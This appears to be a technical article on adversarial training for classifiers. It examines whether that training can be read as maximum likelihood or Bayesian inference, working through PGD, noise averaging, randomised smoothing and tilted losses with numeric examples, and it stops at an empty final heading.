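# Adversarial training read as maximum likelihood or Bayesian inference

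## Adversarial training, likelihood and posterior: what each one is

Adversarial training fits a machine-learning model so that small, deliberately chosen changes to its inputs do less damage to its predictions. For each training example, an algorithm searches for a nearby input on which the model does badly, and the model is trained on that input instead of the original. Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, describe it as the de facto approach to this kind of robustness. Maximum likelihood and Bayesian inference are much older methods that use a probability model of how the data arose to infer which parameter values the data support. Several authors have argued that adversarial training, or something close to it, is a special case of one or the other.

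### Cross-entropy as a negative log-likelihood

Take a classifier with parameters θ, which for a neural network are its weights. Given an input x, say the pixel values of an image, it outputs a probability p(y | x, θ) for every possible label y. If the labels in a training set are independent given their inputs, the probability of all the observed labels together is the product of the individual probabilities. Viewed as a function of θ, with the data held fixed, this product is the likelihood, and maximum likelihood picks the θ that makes it largest. Taking logarithms and changing the sign turns the product into a sum to minimise, the negative log-likelihood (NLL):

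NLL(θ) = Σᵢ −log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ)

With natural logarithms, the negative log-likelihood of an observed label is 0.22 if the model gave it probability 0.8, 0.69 if it gave it 0.5, and 4.61 if it gave it 0.01.

Most deep-learning code minimises this sum under the name cross-entropy loss. The cross-entropy between a target distribution q and a prediction p is −Σ q(y) log p(y). When the target puts all its probability on the observed label, only that label's term is nonzero, and it equals the label's NLL. Lecturers at the University of Cambridge teach "softmax cross-entropy" as a long-winded name for fitting a categorical distribution by maximum likelihood.

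The same fit has a geometric description. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a distribution q is from a distribution p:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) log [p(y) / q(y)]

KL divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. Its value depends on their order, so it is not a distance. For example, with p = (0.5, 0.5) and q = (0.9, 0.1), KL(p ‖ q) is 0.51 and KL(q ‖ p) is 0.37. Cross-entropy equals KL divergence plus a term that does not involve θ, so maximising the likelihood brings the model as close as possible, in KL divergence, to the distribution of the data. IMPRS-GW (2023), a Max Planck research school, includes this equivalence in its machine-learning lectures.

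### Priors, posteriors and weight penalties

A Bayesian adds a prior p(θ), a probability distribution over parameter values that is fixed before seeing the labels. Bayes' theorem combines it with the likelihood into the posterior, the distribution over θ given the data D:

p(θ | D) ∝ p(θ) × Πᵢ p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ)

The maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate is the θ at which the posterior density peaks. Equivalently, it minimises the NLL plus −log p(θ). With a flat prior the second term is constant, so the MAP estimate is the maximum likelihood estimate.

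Practitioners often add a penalty on large weights to the training loss, and this penalty corresponds to the −log p(θ) term in the formula. Under a Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance s² on each weight, that term is, up to a constant, the sum of squared weights divided by 2s², a penalty known as weight decay. A penalty of λ times the sum of absolute weights (an L1 penalty) corresponds in the same way to a Laplace prior, with density proportional to exp(−λ|w|) for each weight. Most code averages the loss over examples, whereas the NLL sums it, so the penalty has to be multiplied by the number of examples to find the prior it implies. With 50,000 examples, a penalty of ½ × 0.0005 times the sum of squared weights on the averaged loss implies a prior variance of 1/(50,000 × 0.0005) = 0.04, or a standard deviation of 0.2.

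MacKay gave this reading of neural-network training in *Bayesian Non-linear Modeling for the Prediction Competition* and conceded that it "adds little new at this stage". Training yields the same parameters whatever the two terms are called. The benefits of the probabilistic reading come later and depend on the first term being a real likelihood.

### Adversarial examples and the min-max objective

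A classifier that fits ordinary data well can still fail on inputs that someone has tampered with. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) defines adversarial examples as inputs with small but intentionally worst-case perturbations that lead a model to a confident wrong answer. In one demonstration, a linear classifier told handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error. When each pixel was moved by 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, in the most harmful direction, the error rose to 99%.

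The usual response is to train against the worst case. Fix a perturbation set, usually all changes δ whose size in some norm is at most ε. In the L∞ norm, the most common choice, that means no single coordinate may change by more than ε. Adversarial training then solves

min over θ of Σᵢ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of −log p(yᵢ | xᵢ + δᵢ, θ)

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues made this min-max problem the standard formulation in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). They trace it to robust optimisation and to Abraham Wald's work on statistical decisions in the 1930s and 1940s, in which a decision-maker guards against the worst case. That tradition does not require a probability distribution for the opponent.

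For a neural network of practical size, the inner maximum has no formula, so training searches for it with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD starts from a random point in the ball around x and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. It moves every coordinate by a fixed step in the direction of the gradient's sign, pulls back any coordinate that has left the ball, and repeats. Cevher (2023) points out in *Adversarial machine learning and generative adversarial networks* that "descent" is a misnomer, because the search increases the loss. The training algorithm then updates θ on the perturbed input as if it were ordinary data. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues took 7 steps of size 2 within a ball of radius 8, on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. The fast gradient sign method needs less computation because it takes a single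 step of size ε. At large ε, networks trained only against this one-step attack showed no resistance to PGD.

Mądry and colleagues tested how well PGD searches by restarting it from 100,000 random points around each of five images. The maxima it found were far apart, but their loss values clustered tightly, with no outliers. This is decent evidence that gradient-based search cannot do much better, though they acknowledge that isolated higher maxima may exist. PGD therefore gives a lower bound on the worst-case loss, and a theorem about the exact objective applies to a trained network only to the extent that this bound is tight.

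The justification for the outer step also has a gap. Mądry and colleagues relied on a corollary of Danskin's theorem, according to which the gradient at one worst perturbation gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) refuted the corollary. Cevher, a co-author, gives a counterexample in his lectures. The maximum of θδ over δ between −1 and 1 is |θ|. At θ = 0 every δ attains this maximum. Choosing δ = 1 gives a gradient of 1, and a step against that gradient makes |θ| larger. The flaw seems to matter little in practice, since PGD training still beat the paper's corrected method on one common type of network. Latorre and colleagues could not explain why.

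A model can also classify an input correctly when its NLL is high. In an example from Cevher with four classes, the first of which is correct, one perturbation moves the prediction to (0.49, 0.51, 0, 0) and another to (0.26, 0.24, 0.25, 0.25). The second has the higher NLL, 1.35 against 0.71, so an attacker who maximises NLL prefers it, but only the first changes the predicted label. This matters because researchers report robustness as robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under attack. In 2017 Mądry and colleagues reached 45.8% on CIFAR-10 against their 20-step attack, with 87.3% on clean images. The usual public benchmark today is RobustBench, which tests models with AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 CIFAR-10 models on it at a radius of 8/255. In the experiments of *Auto-ART* (2026), ten of these range from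 43.21% to 70.69%.

### A linear classifier, worked through

For linear models, the inner maximum has a formula. In logistic regression with labels −1 and +1, p(y | x, w) = 1/(1 + exp(−y w·x)). The margin m = y w·x is positive when the classifier is right and large when it is confidently right. The NLL, log(1 + exp(−m)), falls as m grows, so the worst perturbation is the one that lowers the margin most.

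A perturbation δ changes the margin by y w·δ. The largest value that w·δ can take when ‖δ‖ ≤ 1 is the dual norm of w, written ‖w‖∗. The dual of the L∞ norm is the L1 norm (the sum of absolute values), the dual of L1 is L∞, and the Euclidean norm L2 is its own dual. Within a ball of radius ε the margin can therefore fall by ε‖w‖∗ and no further:

worst-case loss = log(1 + exp(−(m − ε‖w‖∗)))

Goodfellow and colleagues derived the L∞ version. Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training*, give a version for any norm and any convex loss that does not increase with the margin, and show that the resulting training problem is convex.

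For w = (2, −1, 0.5), x = (1, 0.5, 1) and y = +1, the margin is 2 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 2. With ε = 0.25 in the L∞ norm, the worst change moves each coordinate by 0.25 against the sign of its weight, which gives the input (0.75, 0.75, 0.75) and a margin of 1.125. The formula gives the same value, 2 − 0.25 × 3.5 = 1.125.

| Perturbation ball, ε = 0.25 | Dual norm of w | Lowest margin | Probability of the true label | NLL |
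|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.000 | 0.881 | 0.127 |
| L1 | 2.000 | 1.500 | 0.818 | 0.201 |
| L2 | 2.291 | 1.427 | 0.806 | 0.215 |
| L∞ | 3.500 | 1.125 | 0.755 | 0.281 |

With only three coordinates, the attack is mild. But the L1 norm of w grows with the number of inputs, while the L∞ size of the perturbation stays at ε. For a 28-by-28 image with 784 weights of average size 0.02, the same ε = 0.25 reduces the margin by 3.92, enough to overturn a prediction made with 98% confidence. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that this accumulation of tiny changes is the main reason adversarial examples exist.

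The formula resembles an L1 weight penalty, which corresponds to a Laplace prior, but L∞ adversarial training can't be read as MAP estimation with that prior because the term ε‖w‖₁ sits inside the loss. In the example above, the adversary adds 0.154 to the NLL. For a training point with margin 10 and the same weights, it adds about 0.00006. A separate L1 penalty with coefficient 0.25 would add 0.875 however confident the classifier was. Goodfellow and colleagues found that an L1 coefficient of 0.0025 on the first layer of a neural network was already too strong, while adversarial training with ε = 0.25 worked well. A prior over w cannot depend on the labels, but the adversary's increase in the loss does, through the margin, so in any probabilistic reading the adversary has to enter through the term for the data.

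### What makes an objective a likelihood

That term faces a strict requirement. For every θ and every input x, the probabilities of all the possible labels must sum to one:

Σ over y of p(y | x, θ) = 1

A loss is an NLL when exp(−loss), summed over the labels, equals one for every θ. The sum can also equal another constant, as long as it does not depend on θ, because dividing by that constant does not change the best θ. MacKay writes out such a constant when he turns a squared-error loss into a Gaussian likelihood.

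Logistic loss passes the test at any margin. The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m), which is also popular for two-class problems, fails it. If the score w·x is 0, both labels have loss 1, and exp(−loss) summed over the labels is 2e⁻¹ = 0.74. If the score is 1, the losses are 0 and 2 and the sum is 1.14. Because the sum changes with the parameters, exp(−hinge loss) is not a probability, though minimising the hinge loss still produces useful classifiers. The same test applies to the worst-case loss.

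If a training objective is a likelihood, it comes with guarantees, the best known of which is consistency. Consistency means that if the data come from the model at some value θ*, the maximum likelihood estimate converges to θ* as the sample grows. *Consistency of maximum likelihood estimates* (Breheny, 2025) explains that the average log-likelihood ratio between any other θ and θ* tends to minus the KL divergence between their distributions, which is negative unless the distributions coincide. So θ* eventually has a higher likelihood than any single alternative. Guaranteeing that its likelihood is higher than all alternatives at once requires further conditions, such as smoothness and a single peak. Breheny gives an example from Radford Neal in which the model is correct but the estimate converges to 0 when the true value is 2. Neural networks violate the condition that different parameters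 give different distributions, because swapping two hidden units changes the weights but not the predictions. For them, maximum likelihood can at best recover the distribution of labels given inputs.

A likelihood also gives the posterior a definite meaning. If θ is drawn from the prior and the labels from the model, a region with 90% posterior probability contains the true θ 90% of the time. This depends on the scale of the loss. Doubling the cross-entropy does not change its minimiser, but it squares the likelihood, which narrows the posterior as though every example had occurred twice. One can still multiply a prior by exp(−loss) when the loss is not an NLL, as *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* (2025) does with an adversarial loss, but the 90% coverage then no longer follows from Bayes' theorem.

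Model comparison depends most directly on the label probabilities summing to one. Averaging the likelihood over the prior gives the evidence, which is the probability a whole model assigns to the observed data. The evidence is comparable across models because each model's probabilities over all possible data sets sum to one. MacKay (1991) used this approach to compare network architectures, set the strength of weight decay and put error bars on outputs. He also used it to tune 28 penalty constants at once in his winning entry to a 1993 energy-forecasting competition. He ranked whole networks using held-out data instead, because it was harder to compute the evidence accurately enough for that.

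Looking for a likelihood behind adversarial training eventually leads to averaging over random perturbations, either before or after taking the logarithm. If p is the probability the model assigns to the true label, Jensen's inequality gives −log E[p] ≤ E[−log p] because the logarithm is concave, with equality only when p does not vary. Suppose p is 0.9 under one perturbation and 0.1 under another, and the two are equally likely. Averaging the probabilities gives 0.5, which has a negative log-likelihood (NLL) of 0.69, while averaging the two NLLs gives 1.20. Adversarial training would use the NLL under the worse perturbation, which is 2.30.

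Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, average over possible perturbations. They model the attack as a random corruption of the input, called an adversarial channel, whose distribution may depend on the clean input and on θ. They recover adversarial training in the limit where the channel puts all its probability on a single perturbed input and a point estimate replaces the posterior. Whether that limit is still a likelihood depends on which variables the channel's distribution must depend on to select that input, and the worst perturbation of an image depends on its label. This raises the question of whether any probability model has the adversarial training objective as its likelihood.

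## Random perturbations with a fixed distribution give an exact likelihood

A probability model with perturbed inputs is easy to write down if the perturbation is random rather than chosen by an adversary. Suppose that hidden noise δ shifts the input from x to x + δ. The modeller fixes the noise density π(δ) in advance, for example as a Gaussian with known variance, so it depends on neither the parameters θ nor the label y. The label is then drawn from the classifier's distribution at the shifted input, p(y | x + δ, θ).

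### Averaging over a hidden perturbation

By the product rule of probability, the noise and the label together have probability

p(y, δ | x, θ) = π(δ) p(y | x + δ, θ)

The data contain the label but not the noise, so the likelihood of the label comes from integrating over every value the noise might have taken:

r(y | x, θ) = ∫ π(δ) p(y | x + δ, θ) dδ = E[p(y | x + δ, θ)]

This is the marginalised likelihood. Adding it up over the labels shows that it passes the sum-to-one test:

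Σ over y of r(y | x, θ) = ∫ π(δ) [Σ over y of p(y | x + δ, θ)] dδ = ∫ π(δ) dδ = 1

The sum over labels can move inside the integral, past π(δ), because every label shares the same noise density. This would still work if the density depended on θ, as the channels of Arce and colleagues may, since each sum involves a single θ. The benefit of fixing the density in advance is that training can then raise the likelihood only by changing the classifier, not by shifting the noise toward harmless perturbations.

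The logistic classifier from the previous section, with w = (2, −1, 0.5), gives the label +1 a probability of 0.881 at x = (1, 0.5, 1). Suppose random noise moves each coordinate of x up or down by 0.25, with all eight combinations equally likely. The eight noise vectors are the corners of the L∞ ball with ε = 0.25, and one of them is the worst-case perturbation. Across these corners, the probability of +1 ranges from 0.755 to 0.947 and averages 0.868. The probability of −1 averages 0.132, so the two averages sum to one.

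Because r is a real likelihood, we can use the evidence to help choose the noise. In *Optimizing Data Augmentation through Bayesian Model Selection*, Matymov, Tran and colleagues (2025) treat the strength of a perturbation, such as the range of angles for rotating an image, as an unknown in the model. They learn it together with the weights by maximising a lower bound on the evidence, which avoids a separate training run for each candidate range.

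### Noise augmentation minimises an upper bound

Most people who train on noisy inputs use data augmentation instead of computing r. Each time the training algorithm visits an example, it draws a fresh δ and takes a gradient step on −log p(y | x + δ, θ). Averaged over the draws, these steps follow the gradient of E[−log p(y | x + δ, θ)], which takes the logarithm before averaging. By Jensen's inequality, this expectation is at least −log r(y | x, θ). Summing over the training set shows that noise augmentation minimises an upper bound on the exact NLL.

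The bound is not itself an NLL because exp(−loss) does not generally sum to 1 over the labels, as Nabarro, Fortuin and colleagues (2021) point out in *Data augmentation in Bayesian neural networks and the cold posterior effect*. In the example above, the averaged loss is 0.144 for the label +1 and 2.144 for −1, so the sum is 0.866 + 0.117 = 0.983. The sum depends on the parameters, since it would be exactly 1 with all weights at zero.

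For the observed label +1, the exact NLL is 0.142 and the averaged loss is 0.144. When the gap between them is small, it is approximately half the variance of log p across the noise, which here gives 0.003. Matymov and colleagues show that if log p changes by at most L per unit of noise, and the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the gap is at most L²σ²/2. The gap equals this bound when log p is linear in the noise.

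The gap between the averaged loss and the exact NLL becomes large when the classifier is confidently wrong under some perturbations and right under others. Nabarro and colleagues give an example with two equally likely versions of an image, for which a network outputs the scores (10, −10) and (−1, 1). After softmax, the probability of the second class is about 0.000000002 for the first version and 0.88 for the second. If that class is the true label, the average probability is 0.44 and the exact NLL is 0.82, whereas the averaged loss is 10.06. If a classifier outputs only probabilities of 0 or 1, a single wrong answer among the possible perturbations makes the averaged loss infinite.

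The difference comes from how each method weights the gradients from different perturbations. Arce and colleagues derive the gradient of the exact loss from K sampled perturbations as a weighted average of the ordinary gradients. Perturbation k has weight pₖ/(p₁ + … + p_K), where pₖ is the probability of the true label under that perturbation. If the true label has probability 0.9 under one of two perturbations and 0.1 under the other, the first gets 90% of the weight. Noise augmentation weights them equally, and adversarial training gives all the weight to the second. The exact likelihood therefore penalizes a rare bad perturbation the least of the three, which counts against the hope that a proper likelihood will bring robustness.

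Averaging the probabilities of K noisy copies before taking the logarithm gives a loss close to the exact one. With K = 1 this is ordinary augmentation, and the bound tightens as K grows. Nabarro and colleagues also tried a model with a small, fixed list of permitted perturbations, for which the exact likelihood is a finite sum. On CIFAR-10, the test log-likelihood of one of their networks rose with K and levelled off at about K = 8. Tightening the bound did not improve robustness in a test by Arce and colleagues with randomised attacks on handwritten digits. With 50 samples per image, accuracy under PGD was 83% for averaged losses and 74% for averaged probabilities, though the standard deviations were 14 and 9 points.

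Counting every noisy copy as a new training example is a worse shortcut. K copies narrow the posterior roughly as multiplying the loss by K would, even though a person labelled only the original image, so the copies' labels are not independent. Nabarro and colleagues note that a continuous range of rotations would give infinitely many copies, and the prior would then have no influence on the posterior.

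Bayesian neural networks often predict better with a "cold" posterior, one sharpened by raising it to a power greater than one. Nabarro and colleagues found that this effect persisted when they made the likelihood valid by averaging probabilities, both with the exact likelihood and with the tighter bound. This is evidence against some researchers' earlier suspicion that the improper likelihood of data augmentation caused the effect. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) sets aside the question of validity and studies the prior multiplied by exp(−averaged loss) as a generalised posterior.

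### Small noise as a smoothness penalty

Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, worked out what noise augmentation does when the noise is small. Take a network with a single output f(x), a target t and the squared error ½(f(x) − t)². Let the noise have mean zero and variance η² in each coordinate, with no correlation between coordinates. Expanding f(x + δ) to second order in δ and averaging over the noise removes the terms that are linear in δ and leaves

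½(f − t)² + ½η² Σᵢ [(∂f/∂xᵢ)² + (f − t) ∂²f/∂xᵢ²]

The last term can be negative, so it would be a poor penalty to minimise directly. Bishop showed that it drops out near the minimum. With plenty of data and a flexible enough network, f(x) there is close to the average target at x, so f − t averages to nearly zero. This leaves ½η² times the sum of squared slopes. Penalties on a function's derivatives are called Tikhonov regularisation, and they favour functions that change slowly with the input.

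For two-class cross-entropy, if p is the predicted probability of one class, the penalty is

½η² Σᵢ (∂p/∂xᵢ)² / [p(1 − p)]

In logistic regression this penalty equals ½η² p(1 − p) times the sum of squared weights. It resembles weight decay, but it shrinks as the prediction becomes more confident. In the running example η² is 0.0625 and the squared weights sum to 5.25, so the penalty is 0.017. Adding it to the clean NLL of 0.127 gives 0.144, which matches the averaged loss.

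Bishop's result holds for the averaged loss but not for the exact likelihood. The Jensen gap in the example is 0.003 if the label is +1 and 0.121 if it is −1. Weighting these by the classifier's own probabilities, 0.88 and 0.12, gives 0.017 again. In general, for small noise and labels that follow the model, the expected gap equals the smoothness penalty. The exact likelihood is highest when the noise-averaged prediction r matches the label frequencies, and r can match them even if the underlying p is steeper than those frequencies. In Bishop's limit, the pressure towards smoothness therefore comes entirely from the Jensen gap, the part of the averaged loss that is not a likelihood.

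### Does the label come from the clean input or the perturbed one?

The derivation of r assumed that the label is generated from the shifted input. In most attacks, the input is altered after its label is set, as when someone edits a photograph of a cat. Arce and colleagues model both orders and obtain a different defence from each.

The model for the training-time defence, called proactive, assumes that each clean input produces a hidden perturbed input and that the label depends on the perturbed one. The posterior is proportional to the prior times the product of r(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ) over the training examples. At test time the input x′ may already be perturbed, so the classifier applies p(y | x′, θ) to it as received and averages over the posterior. This defence doesn't need a model of the distribution of clean inputs.

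The test-time defence, which they call reactive, starts from a classifier trained in the ordinary way on clean data. Here the label depends on a clean input x that nobody sees at test time, and x′ is only a corrupted trace of it. For given parameters, the prediction averages over the clean inputs that could have produced x′:

p(y | x′, θ) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(x | x′) dx, where p(x | x′) ∝ p(x) p(x′ | x)

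This requires a distribution p(x) for clean inputs. Arce and colleagues use the stored training set in its place and weight each training input by how likely the channel is to turn it into x′. In a full Bayesian treatment, x′ is also evidence about θ, and they test versions that use this evidence and versions that don't. The method needs the training data for every prediction. It also needs a formula for the channel's density, which attacks based on iterative search usually lack.

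The test-time model describes tampering more literally. The training-time model assumes, as a useful fiction, that the training inputs were perturbed, and its likelihood is exact under that assumption. The choice of model affects the predictions, as Arce and colleagues prove with a small example in which nearly every quantity has a formula.

In the example a single number x has a Gaussian distribution with mean zero. The channel stretches it by a known factor and adds Gaussian noise, x′ = (1 + ε)x + ν. The label is θx plus Gaussian noise, θ has a Gaussian prior centred on zero, and the training set is one clean pair (x₁, y₁). In the test-time model the posterior for θ is Gaussian, with some mean μ and variance v. The clean input given x′ is also Gaussian, with mean λx′ and variance τ². The variance of the predicted label is then

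Var(noise in y) + λ²x′²v + τ²(μ² + v)

In the training-time model, channel noise adds a term proportional to θ² to the variance of the training label, so the posterior for θ is no longer Gaussian. If the posterior variance is v′, the predicted label has variance Var(noise in y) + x′²v′. The two models can agree at every x′ only if they agree at x′ = 0, which requires τ²(μ² + v) = 0. Since v is positive, τ² must be zero, so x′ determines x exactly.

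For example, if every variance in the set-up is 1, ε is 0 and the training pair is (1, 1), then the test-time model has μ = 0.5, v = 0.5, λ = 0.5 and τ² = 0.5. For the training-time model, numerical integration gives a posterior mean for θ of about 0.27 and a variance of about 0.66.

| Test input x′ | Test-time model: mean, variance | Training-time model: mean, variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 1.38 | 0, 1.00 |
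| 2 | 0.50, 1.88 | 0.55, 3.6 |

At x′ = 0, the training-time model uses the input as given, so uncertainty about θ has no effect, but the test-time model includes the possibility that the clean input was not zero. The two models generally still disagree when the channel has no noise. For example, if the channel only multiplies each input by a known factor, the models apply the same prior for θ to inputs on different scales.

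### Randomised smoothing as a limit

Randomised smoothing is a well-known special case of the test-time model. It turns any classifier f into one that outputs the label f gives most often when Gaussian noise is added to the input. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved a tight guarantee for it in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. If f returns the top class with probability p_A > ½ under noise of standard deviation σ, no perturbation with L2 norm below σΦ⁻¹(p_A) can change the smoothed label, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard Gaussian cumulative distribution. With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, this bound is 0.64.

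Arce and colleagues reach the same classifier in three steps. They replace the posterior over parameters with a point estimate, take p(x) to be flat near the received input, and let the channel add Gaussian noise with variance σ² to each coordinate. Bayes' theorem then gives p(x | x′) ∝ exp(−‖x′ − x‖²/2σ²). This expression is symmetric in x and x′, so the clean input has a Gaussian distribution centred on x′, and the prediction is

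E[p(y | x′ + δ, θ)], with δ Gaussian of variance σ² in each coordinate

The formula is the same as for r, but the noise now represents uncertainty about which clean input produced a corrupted one, whereas in the training-time model it corrupts a clean input. The flat prior is the strongest of the three assumptions, since most points near a photograph are not photographs. In the linear-Gaussian example, a flat prior would raise λ from 0.5 to 1, so the model would no longer pull a received input towards typical values.

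The robustness guarantee does not depend on this derivation, because the theorem of Cohen and colleagues holds for any f, however it was trained, and requires no prior over images. Smoothing does not change the decisions of a linear classifier with two classes. For a neural network, the radius is useful only if f classifies noisy inputs well, so Cohen and colleagues train f with Gaussian noise augmentation. They justify this with the Jensen bound. The averaged loss is an upper bound on −log E[p], which approximates the negative log-probability that f classifies a noisy input correctly.

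The order of logarithm and average also matters when attacking a smoothed classifier. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, maximise −log E[p]. Cohen and colleagues had tried maximising E[−log p] and found the attack ineffective. A few noise draws on which f is confidently wrong can greatly increase the averaged loss while barely changing the averaged probability, which determines the smoothed label.

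### Random noise as an early defence

When Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the fast gradient sign method in 2014, they remarked that adversarial training can be seen as minimising an upper bound on the expected loss when each input coordinate receives uniform noise between −ε and ε. The bound holds because the largest loss in a box is at least as large as the average loss there, but it can be loose. In the running example, where the noise is on the corners of the box, the exact NLL is 0.142, the averaged loss is 0.144 and the worst-case loss is 0.281.

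Goodfellow and colleagues also tested whether random noise could replace adversarial perturbations in training. They trained networks on handwritten digits and attacked them with the fast gradient sign method at ε = 0.25. The error rate was 89.4% for a network with no defence, 86.2% for one trained with ε randomly added to or subtracted from each pixel, and 90.4% for one trained with uniform noise. Adversarial training reduced the error rate to 17.9%, though against the same kind of attack used in training.

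They attributed the failure to the noise having zero mean, which makes its average component in any given direction zero. In the earlier example with 784 weights, the worst perturbation lowers the margin by 3.92. Random changes of ±0.25 mostly cancel, so the resulting shift in the margin has a standard deviation of only 0.14. The noise can equal the worst perturbation, but only with probability 1 in 2⁷⁸⁴.

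## From the average perturbation to the worst one

Noise augmentation and the exact likelihood both average over random perturbations, so the worst perturbation, which has probability 1 in 2⁷⁸⁴, barely affects either. Adversarial training depends only on that perturbation. But all three objectives belong to one family of losses and differ only in how they average over the same noise.

### The tilted loss

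As before, the modeller fixes a noise density π(δ) in advance. Let ℓ(δ) = −log p(y | x + δ, θ) be the NLL of the observed label under the perturbation δ. For any nonzero number γ, the tilted loss is

L_γ = (1/γ) log E[exp(γ ℓ(δ))]

where the expectation runs over δ. When γ is positive, the exponential inflates large losses before the averaging, so harmful perturbations count for more than their share. When γ is negative, harmless perturbations do. Taking the logarithm and dividing by γ brings the result back to the scale of a loss.

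Li, Beirami and colleagues (2020), in *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization*, studied this formula as a training objective, but averaged over training examples instead of perturbations. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, wrote it for random perturbations of an input. *Generalization and Robustness of the Tilted Empirical Risk* (2024) equates the formula's population version with entropic risk, which Howard and Matheson introduced into decision theory in 1972.

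Since exp(γℓ) equals p^(−γ), where p is the probability of the observed label, the definition can be rearranged as

exp(−L_γ) = (E[p^(−γ)])^(−1/γ)

The right-hand side is a power mean of p, a family that includes the arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means. Take the earlier example of two equally likely perturbations that give the true label probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1:

| γ | Type of mean | Mean probability | Tilted loss |
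|---|---|---|---|
| −∞ | Largest value | 0.90 | 0.105 |
| −1 | Arithmetic | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| 0 | Geometric | 0.30 | 1.204 |
| +1 | Harmonic | 0.18 | 1.715 |
| +∞ | Smallest value | 0.10 | 2.303 |

At γ = −1 the formula reduces to −log E[p], the exact marginalised NLL. As γ approaches zero, the tilted loss tends to E[ℓ], the averaged loss of noise augmentation, because exp(γℓ) is close to 1 + γℓ. As γ grows towards +∞, the largest loss dominates the expectation, which gives the worst-case loss of adversarial training. This limit ignores any set of perturbations that has probability zero under π, as Robey and colleagues point out, but that makes no difference when the loss is continuous in δ and the noise can reach every part of the perturbation set.

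As γ goes to −∞, only the most favourable perturbation counts. Treating each perturbation as an unknown constant and fitting it by maximum likelihood along with θ gives the same objective. The fitted perturbation is the one that makes the observed label most probable, whereas an attacker looks for the one that makes it least probable.

Negative tilts are useful when some of the data are wrong. Li and colleagues replaced 40% of the training targets in a drug-discovery data set with random numbers and fitted a linear regression with γ = −2, taking the tilted average over examples. The typical test error was 1.10, compared with 2.83 for ordinary least squares and 1.07 for a fit to the uncorrupted examples alone. Statisticians would call that fit robust because it gives less weight to the examples with the largest losses. Adversarial training is robust in a different sense, and it concentrates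 on the largest losses.

### Why the loss rises with γ

The losses in the table increase from top to bottom, and this holds for any model and any noise. To prove it, define a reweighted noise density

q_γ(δ) = π(δ) exp(γ ℓ(δ)) / E[exp(γ ℓ)]

and write K(γ) = log E[exp(γℓ)], so that L_γ = K(γ)/γ. The derivative of K is the average loss under q_γ, which gives

dL_γ/dγ = (γ E_q[ℓ] − K(γ)) / γ²

The definition of q_γ also gives log(q_γ/π) = γℓ − K(γ). Averaging this under q_γ produces the numerator above, which is therefore a KL divergence:

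dL_γ/dγ = KL(q_γ ‖ π) / γ² ≥ 0

The divergence is zero only if every perturbation gives the same loss. As γ approaches 0, the derivative tends to half the variance of ℓ, so the loss is also increasing at γ = 0. *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning* (Li, Beirami and colleagues, 2021) states the result for a restricted class of models that excludes neural networks, but the argument here requires only that the expectations exist.

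So for every θ, the exact NLL is at most the averaged loss, which is at most the worst-case loss. The slope at γ = 0 also explains the earlier estimate of the Jensen gap, which is the drop in loss from γ = 0 to γ = −1.

### Inference and attack have opposite signs

Differentiating the tilted loss with respect to θ gives

∇L_γ = E[exp(γℓ) ∇ℓ] / E[exp(γℓ)] = E_q[∇ℓ]

The gradient is thus a weighted average for every γ, with the weight on each perturbation proportional to its noise probability times p^(−γ). In the example, these weights match the earlier ones for the three objectives, including 0.9 and 0.1 for the exact likelihood at γ = −1. At γ = +1 those two weights are reversed.

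At γ = −1, the weights are proportional to π(δ) p(y | x + δ, θ), so by Bayes' theorem they form the posterior distribution of the hidden perturbation given the label. Expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard algorithm for maximum likelihood with hidden variables, uses the same weights. It computes this posterior at the current θ, then holds it fixed and refits θ to the possible perturbed inputs, weighting each by its posterior probability. For an image labelled "cat", the posterior gives more weight to perturbations that leave the image looking like a cat.

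An adversary reasons in the other direction. The tilted losses at −1 and +1 can be written as two optimisation problems over a distribution q of perturbations:

L₋₁ = min over q of { E_q[ℓ] + KL(q ‖ π) }

L₊₁ = max over q of { E_q[ℓ] − KL(q ‖ π) }

Inference minimizes the average loss under q plus a penalty for departing from the noise density π, while the adversary maximizes the average loss minus the same penalty. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the inference objective is 0.325 + 0.368 = 0.693. With the weights reversed, the adversary's objective is 2.083 − 0.368 = 1.715.

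For other positive values of γ, the adversary's penalty is KL(q ‖ π)/γ, as Li and colleagues (2021) show. As γ grows, the penalty vanishes and the best q concentrates on the worst perturbation. Dong, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning*, encountered this collapse when they let an adversary choose a distribution of perturbations instead of a single perturbation. To prevent it, they added λ times the entropy of q, a measure of how spread out q is, to the adversary's objective. If the adversary may choose any density on the perturbation set, their inner problem equals the tilted loss for uniform noise with γ = 1/λ, plus a constant that does not affect training.

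The change of sign also removes a guarantee that EM provides. In EM, the expression inside the minimum, with q held fixed, is an upper bound on the exact NLL and equals it at the current θ, so any new θ that lowers the bound also lowers the NLL. For an adversary with q held fixed, the corresponding expression is a lower bound on the tilted loss, so training can lower the bound while the tilted loss rises.

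### How large γ has to be

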